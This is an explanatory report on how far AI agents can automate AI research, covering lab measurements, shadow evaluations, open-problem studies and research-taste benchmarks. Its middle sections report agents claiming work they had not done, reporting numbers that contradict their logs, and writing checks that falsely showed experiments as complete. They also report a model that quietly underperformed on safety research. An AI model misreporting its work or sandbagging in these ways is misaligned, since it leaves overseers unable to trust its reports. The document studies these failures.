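In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The ratio measures only activity, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday.

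OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers had stepped in at least once on over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

AI also helped with more than writing code. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and computing power may become a tighter limit.

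In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which measures the share of tasks that agents finished without human help. According to The Rundown AI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. By then, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers used as much as $23,000.

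The average hides large differences between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that coding agents have estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. This may be partly because monitoring involves watching for a clear signal, while serving code has to fit into a large, fast-changing system without slowing it down.

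OpenAI cautions that researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so the rise could reflect better models, better choices of task, or both. Task choice alone could have a large effect. If a team first gave agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, then shifted to 80% monitoring, overall success would rise from 52% to 68% even if the agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving. Task choice can also lower the measured rate, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks.

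The value of a given success rate also depends on how long it takes to check an agent's work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, needs half an hour to check the result, and can salvage nothing from a failure. Delegating then saves about 11 minutes on average at a 23% success rate and about 53 minutes at 46%, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. Uplift can therefore stay near zero for a type of work until agents become reliable enough at it to be worth checking, then rise sharply.

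### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts most of this evidence but still expects no takeoff. Lambert says an intelligence explosion requires that models keep improving themselves, that each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and that friction does not cancel out the gains. Lambert argues in Interconnects that friction will undermine all three conditions.

One source of friction is that agents do best at improving a single number, such as a model's error at predicting text, and a lower error does not always make a model more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out for getting many improvements to work together in one model. In post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, where a gain on one test can easily make the model worse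 elsewhere.

Adding agents also has diminishing returns, partly because copies of one model tend to propose the same solutions. Lambert applies Amdahl's law to argue that however many agents a company runs, the intuition of its few best researchers and the time experiments take will limit its progress. Company politics is a smaller obstacle. AI's local improvements today use less than $1 million of resources a day, but Lambert doubts that companies would let agents run experiments entirely on their own with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

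Lambert treats much of the gain from automated engineering as a one-time step. Better infrastructure lets researchers run more experiments from then on, but does not by itself make the next improvement larger. Lambert therefore predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. A fast year is consistent with this argument, but gains that kept growing after engineering was largely automated would refute it.

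The main reply is that uplift has been rising too quickly to look like a one-time jump. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff probably exaggerate, but a constant exaggeration would not produce a steep rise. The company's code output per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter, and 8 times in the one after. Kwa argues that wordier code cannot explain most of this increase, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level. But Kwa also suspects that people waste more time on needless code as coding gets easier, so the bias in these numbers may be growing too.

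Estimates of the research speedup have also risen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI sped up its research a good deal but less than twofold. The private version of that statement gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

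METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, it sped up research by a factor of about 1.8. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

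Whether Lambert is right depends heavily on the share *s* in the bottleneck formula. The speedup levels off if AI only gets faster at the kinds of work it already does, but the ceiling rises each time AI takes over a new kind of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the Claude-led share grew from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind it.

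In November, OpenAI's researchers still criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". In the sample of ideas that OpenAI examined, the researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the main phase of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

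## How AI agents do on open-ended research projects

OpenAI's researchers have the most success delegating jobs like monitoring a training run, where an agent has a clear signal to watch. A whole research project rarely has such a signal. Someone has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognize when an approach has failed and start over. Forecasters who expect a large research speedup often assume that agents will soon handle such projects from start to finish, while people only judge the results.

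### Where a program keeps score

Agents already beat experts on some verifiable research tasks, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several examples. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect's agents beat the company's human baseline by searching through training configurations on a large scale. Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher is a group of agents working in parallel on the safety problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. A program scores each method by the strong model's resulting performance, and in a limited comparison the agents did better than human researchers. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model and a fixed amount of time to improve the model's answers on question-answering tests.

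In all three, an agent can propose a change, run it and keep it if the score goes up, which researchers call hill-climbing. This suits agents because they can make hundreds of attempts, and a bad one uses only some computing power. Hill-climbing does not help an agent decide which question to ask or when to abandon a line of work, because no score shows it the right choice.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work at leading AI companies is hill-climbing on well-specified goals, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know.

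### Why accepted papers prove little

Some developers have tested their systems on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

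Conference reviewing is too noisy for one acceptance to prove much. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers independently. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because NeurIPS rejects most submissions, this meant that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also does not expect reviewers to check every line, and a reviewer with only a few hours may not notice that a result is wrong.

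Selective reporting makes the problem worse, because an AI system can write papers cheaply and its developer need not disclose the rejections. If reviewers accept one bad paper in ten, a developer that submits 20 bad papers has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. An acceptance would be more informative if the developer announced in advance how many papers it would submit and then reported every decision.

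### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, designed an open-ended test graded by experts, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The test also resembles the delegation that optimists expect, in which a researcher hands over a question and judges the result.

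The group used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that developers can measure, and adjust by changing the model's internal numbers. The TabPFN paper, whose lead author is at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the data changed without hurting accuracy.

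Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use tools, start helper agents and keep notes. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, its own virtual computer and web access. The human authors worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set budgets large enough for real progress. The agents could get feedback on their drafts from a helper agent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

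The organizers stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, asked for a more readable rewrite, and added 24 hours to the original five days because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

Neither paper came close to acceptance:

| What the authors graded | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
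| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected most to its logic. The agent had tested a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

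The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical problem they could not solve. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also made a minor but interesting finding. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but in the agent's experiments, training on only the style of such answers did not.

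Before the runs, the organizers asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. The group underestimated the agents' engineering, but the papers turned out worse than many of them had thought likely.

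### Five ways the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures.

The agents showed poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and treated a failed test as a refutation. They started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly pushed them toward weaker ones. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test gave some positive results.

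The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which recommended accepting early drafts. Where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or reframed the question, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was accurate but of little interest. The organizers disagree about the cause, and some blame poor reasoning or fixation on an early idea rather than a lack of creativity.

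A closely related problem was a failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the alarm was impossible, and it never reconsidered. It could have handed the question to a helper that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but it rarely used helpers to start again. The organizers admit that the task may have encouraged this outcome, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed.

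The agents managed their resources badly too. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before a deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft. The organizers suspect that models trained on human writing have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour. PostTrainBench's organizers also had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early.

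The last failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules that it acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The organizers had paid for a review for each agent, but only one agent used it. During a project that lasts days, an agent has to condense its record of earlier work to fit the amount of text it can process at once, and the condensed record can leave out instructions.

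The last two failures look easiest to fix, since ordinary software can check a page limit or restart an agent that stops too soon. The other three matter more for skepticism about research speedups because they concern the judgment that skeptics expect AI to lack.

### A second model, and the limits of two papers

A rerun helps separate these possibilities. The organizers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a loop restarted it and gave it a new AI review of its draft.

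This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Restarting the agent kept it from stopping early but did not produce a good paper, which suggests that poor judgment was the more serious problem.

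Two papers and a handful of runs are a small sample. The graders may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents' own AI reviewer had no earlier answers of its own, and it also rejected every draft, though usually less severely. This is partial reassurance at best, since that reviewer might reject everything, and the most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The core team members disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

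The test may have set the bar too high. The agents had six days to produce work fit for a top conference, on a question that had taken people months. Much useful research inside AI companies is more incremental. But the time limit does little to explain the poor results of agents that stopped early or spent their money too fast.

The models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also now have stronger successors. The organizers could not fairly test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but newer models have since overtaken those too. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The shadow evaluations are therefore good evidence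 about agents in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about agents at the end of the year.

Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, had specialized AI systems write full papers in the natural sciences, which experts compared with published originals. Unlike in the shadow evaluations, the systems may have seen the answers. In AI research, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

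If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents, which would make open-ended research more like a verifiable task and favor the optimists. Kirgis and colleagues note that their agents were better at finding faults in a paper than at writing a good one. But both rejected drafts were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good paper.

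### Newer models on open scientific problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues reported a larger test in *Into the Unknown* (October 2026). They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, possible to carry out entirely in code, and worth publishing if done well. The scientists also specified what a successful paper would have to establish. This produced 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science.

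About half of the problems are exploratory, with no single number to improve. In one, an agent has to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The agent must work out which experiments would answer that question before running any.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit. The organizers turned the scientists' requirements into checklists and used an AI judge to apply them. A paper counted as valid only if it passed every item in three areas:

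- Integrity: the reported work really took place, and the numbers match the logs.
- Completeness: the agent handed in all the required code and records.
- Sufficiency: the paper meets the scientist's own conditions for success.

None of the 135 papers was valid. Only one was both honest and complete, and it did not meet the scientist's conditions.

The standard is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single item. Nobody had yet pursued these follow-ups, so no human papers exist to show how often a competent scientist would pass every item. The average share of items passed is more informative, and it rose clearly from one generation of models to the next. Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the shadow evaluations, met 60% of the items specific to the research problems, Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol met 75%, and GPT-6 Astra met 84%. When the organizers lowered the pass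 mark to 90% of items, GPT-6 Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of its 15 papers.

GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own. Any favoritism toward itself would have raised its scores, which makes its ranking less reliable but does not explain why it also produced no valid paper.

Some of the agents' failures match those in the shadow evaluations. The organizers read 64 of the runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too easily satisfied with its own checks. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to check for missing results, but based it on the list of experiments it had launched rather than the ones it had planned. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or accepted a weaker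 solution instead of fixing it. An agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

The integrity results matter most for deciding whether to delegate research to agents. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity part of the checklist. In 90 the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it had not. The newest models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers and Opus 5.5 on four, while Opus 4.8 failed on all 15.

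This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had hidden or misrepresented experiments in its final papers. Helper agents had invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The two studies also tested for different things. A single careless mismatch between paper and code can fail the integrity checklist, and much of what it catches may be sloppiness.

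Sloppiness and deceit create about as much work as each other for the person who delegated the research, because either way someone has to compare the paper with the code and logs. People would also need to trust that a model is trying, but OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research.

None of the 15 problems is about building better language models, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI research. But the problems are computational, like AI research, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same agents to show better judgment on AI companies' own open questions.

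### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested agents on its own open-ended work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, held in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, studying AI data centers and planning research. Each model had one attempt per task, with roughly the information a new employee would get and no human help.

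In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff graded AI agents' work by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

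A score of 65% does not mean that AI does 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have passed the easier items, and that a supervisor would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find and fix the faults, so most of the benefit comes only once AI can do a task acceptably without repairs. For example, Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

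Epoch AI tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Epoch AI graded both rounds the same way, the best score by an Anthropic model rose 17 points in under a month. Two Claude models met the standard expected of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

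The remaining weaknesses in research resembled those in the other tests. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a reason against using AI reviewers as a training signal for research, because agents would learn to produce what the reviewers already like.

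## Research taste: choosing which experiments to run

The agents in the shadow evaluations handled the engineering well but lacked the research taste to choose good experiments. Research taste matters for timelines because it determines how much a company learns from each hour of chip time. Many skeptics expect AI to acquire it last.

### What counts as taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It separates taste from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments.

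*TastyBench*, a research update that Parv Mahajan and colleagues posted in December 2025, divides taste by the scale of the decision. Strategic taste is choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste is choosing how to work on it. If a team thinks its models lose track of long documents, deciding to spend three months on that problem instead of five others takes strategic taste. Trying the simplest fix on a small model, and dropping it because the gain is no bigger than chance variation, takes tactical taste. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a test of biological data analysis, uses "research taste" mainly for tactical decisions, such as which questions a dataset can support and when to revise the initial plan. A good result on one test of taste therefore may not carry over to another.

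Research taste is separate from engineering skill, since a researcher can write flawless code for a pointless experiment. It is also separate from originality, which supplies the ideas that taste chooses among, so an inventive researcher may have terrible taste. Someone who never has a new idea but reliably spots which published method will work has excellent taste.

### Why forecasters treat taste as extra computing power

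Suppose two researchers each have enough machines to run 40 experiments a month. One chooses better experiments and finds an improvement every 10 runs on average, while the other needs 40. The first finds four improvements a month, and the second would need four times as many machines to match that. In general, if a share *p* of the experiments a researcher picks lead to an improvement, each improvement takes 1/*p* runs on average. Doubling *p* therefore has the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments.

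Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that research speed grows with compute raised to the power 0.45, gives a rough idea of the value of better taste. Under this rule, doubling experimental compute makes research about 1.37 times faster. Taste that halves the number of experiments needed could help more than that, because it also reduces the labor of writing, watching and interpreting them. If all of that labor fell by half too, research would go twice as fast.

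*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a comment in an online discussion of AI takeoff, takes this idea to its limit. The commenter argues that a researcher with enough taste can infer the next design from past experiments, without running new ones. If each doubling of AI's taste also took less time than the last, taste alone would produce runaway progress, the "Tastularity" of the title. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the AI Futures Model, a well-known forecasting model, is highly sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves.

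Even if researchers always chose the right experiments, most companies would still want at least one run to confirm each gain before building it into an expensive model. Perfect choices would then save at most a factor of ten for a researcher who already needs only 10 runs per improvement, unless those choices also led to bigger improvements.

### Why taste looks hard to train

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* explains why taste once looked like the hardest ability for AI to replace. The internet has little training data on open-ended judgment calls and no reliable signal of which ones were right. Good judgment comes from long immersion in a community, and the resulting intuitions are hard to write down. Using another AI model as the judge works poorly because these judges tend to give everything a middling score.

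Feedback on big decisions is also slow and noisy. Suppose 10% of an excellent researcher's projects succeed, compared with 5% of an average researcher's. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 150 finished projects, or nearly 40 years of work if each project takes three months. A large company can pool the records of hundreds of researchers, which helps, but a project's outcome also depends on the skill of whoever carried it out.

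Experts also disagree about which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected safety researchers' preferences between research proposals and compared them with other researchers' preferences. At first the two agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If experts' choices are mostly noise, a model cannot learn much from them, but human taste also gives people little advantage over AI.

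### Judging proposals that no program can score

Several teams have tested research taste without running any experiments. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for quality. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and ranked them by how fast they gathered citations over the following 15 months. Models then read descriptions of two papers at a time and picked the more promising one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the ranking about equally poorly, and longer descriptions helped little.

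Mahajan and colleagues were confident that these models did not have superhuman taste, but they could not say the models were worse than people, because no people took the test. Citations are also a flawed measure, since they favor famous authors and fashionable topics as well as good ideas.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' research proposals with what whole research communities went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and the team checked how closely these matched the same communities' 2026 publications. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A model that proposed something better than what people went on to do would also score badly, so the study is better evidence about how well models predict a field than about how well they could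 improve it.

*TASTE*, short for The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, compares models with experts more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as what research would help when new attacks look nothing like the ones in a company's tests. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

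Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a favorite. The researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed on the favorite about 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 picked the favorite 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues found no other model that did clearly better than chance. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

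Part of Fable 5's shortfall comes from a specific bias. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favor the one that answered it best, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. A model that errs this consistently is applying the wrong criterion, which is probably easier to correct than having no criterion.

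The human side of the comparison is also weak. Researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which the models did not have. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows whether the favorites would have led to better research. *TASTE* therefore measures how well models predict experts' opinions, and the best model did worse at this than experts who had discussed their disagreements.

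### Choosing the next step in a real session

Anthropic studied smaller decisions, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that they later had to recover from. Anthropic showed models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

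*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* abandons the skeptical view because of this result, reasoning that at 50% a person's taste is no longer better than the model's. That does not follow, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong, and it warns that the comparison is not like-for-like. A fair test would include the many moments when the person chose well.

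The judge was also a Claude model, which may favor steps that resemble its own. Nobody tried the proposed steps, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

### TasteVal: running the experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built a test called *TasteVal* that doesn't rely on opinions or hypothetical outcomes. Someone runs every experiment, and a program scores the results. The test covers only the tactical part of taste, which is how well a researcher designs experiments for a fixed problem and learns from them.

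The study splits the work between two roles to keep coding ability out of the comparison. The Researcher, which is either a person or the model under test, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without knowing whether the Researcher is human. Two AI monitors check the messages. One rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate low-level details, and the other stops the Coder from revealing hidden test scores or offering its own suggestions.

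The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an extra one that they did not use. It asks the Researcher to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from Mandarin to Zulu. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error at predicting clean text across the languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later choices. The Researcher must then decide whether to use the next run to test, for example, removing spam or repeating the scarce Zulu text.

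Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The comparison favors the humans because it uses the best expert attempt on each task but the average of six attempts for models.

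The main measure is the compute multiplier. Suppose the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computing, and a model reaches the same score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2, because it got as much from each hour as the expert would get from two. If the model never matches the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert needed only 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across attempts and tasks. The table also shows how good the final results were, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

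| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt. Its average attempt cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. The efficiency multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5 months. The intervals for single models are wide because results vary enormously between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

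The quality of the final results rose more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant break in December 2025. The two trends are compatible because improvements become harder to find as a project goes on. Near the expert's level, a slightly better result corresponds to many hours of computing. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the multiplier rose fourfold while the final result became 2.4 times as good. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose almost fourfold again, but the final result became only 1.24 times as good.

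Some of the sudden acceleration therefore probably comes from models reaching the flat part of the curve. The models still save computing power on these tasks, but a 2.3-fold saving corresponded to a result only 14% better than the expert's, and the savings would be smaller in research where progress does not flatten in the same way.

### What models do differently from experts

Records of the attempts show that models and experts succeed in different ways. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later threw out any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. It also put several training runs into one experiment, while experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea midway.

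Models make up for some of this by thinking more. Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum. In one variant, Jaffe and Sherburn made the model keep thinking during each experiment until the experiment finished or the model had generated at least 200,000 tokens. The model often wrote down predictions and the conditions under which it would cancel a run. This made it an estimated further 1.38 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain, and the attempts cost 53% more. Extra thinking can therefore replace some experiments, which is one way around a shortage of computing power.

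Predicting results would replace more experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the test, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score will match the previous one and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than a doubling every three months, and it suggests that an automated researcher that needs no experiments is some way off, even on small, tidy problems.

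### How much of the skeptic's claim survives

The claim that AI cannot learn to choose experiments well is now hard to defend. The best model outperformed the best of several experienced people on problems that were new to it. Jaffe and Sherburn note that developers may not yet be training models for taste directly. If they aren't, the improvement could be a by-product of general progress, and direct training might speed it up.

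The narrower claim, that AI lacks taste where nothing provides a score, has held up better. Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead of the best experts in *TasteVal* but close to chance in *TASTE*. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts in *TasteVal*, yet graders rejected both papers it wrote in the shadow evaluations. The tests differ in subject and method, so the contrast is not proof, but one would expect it if a reliable score partly substituted for taste.

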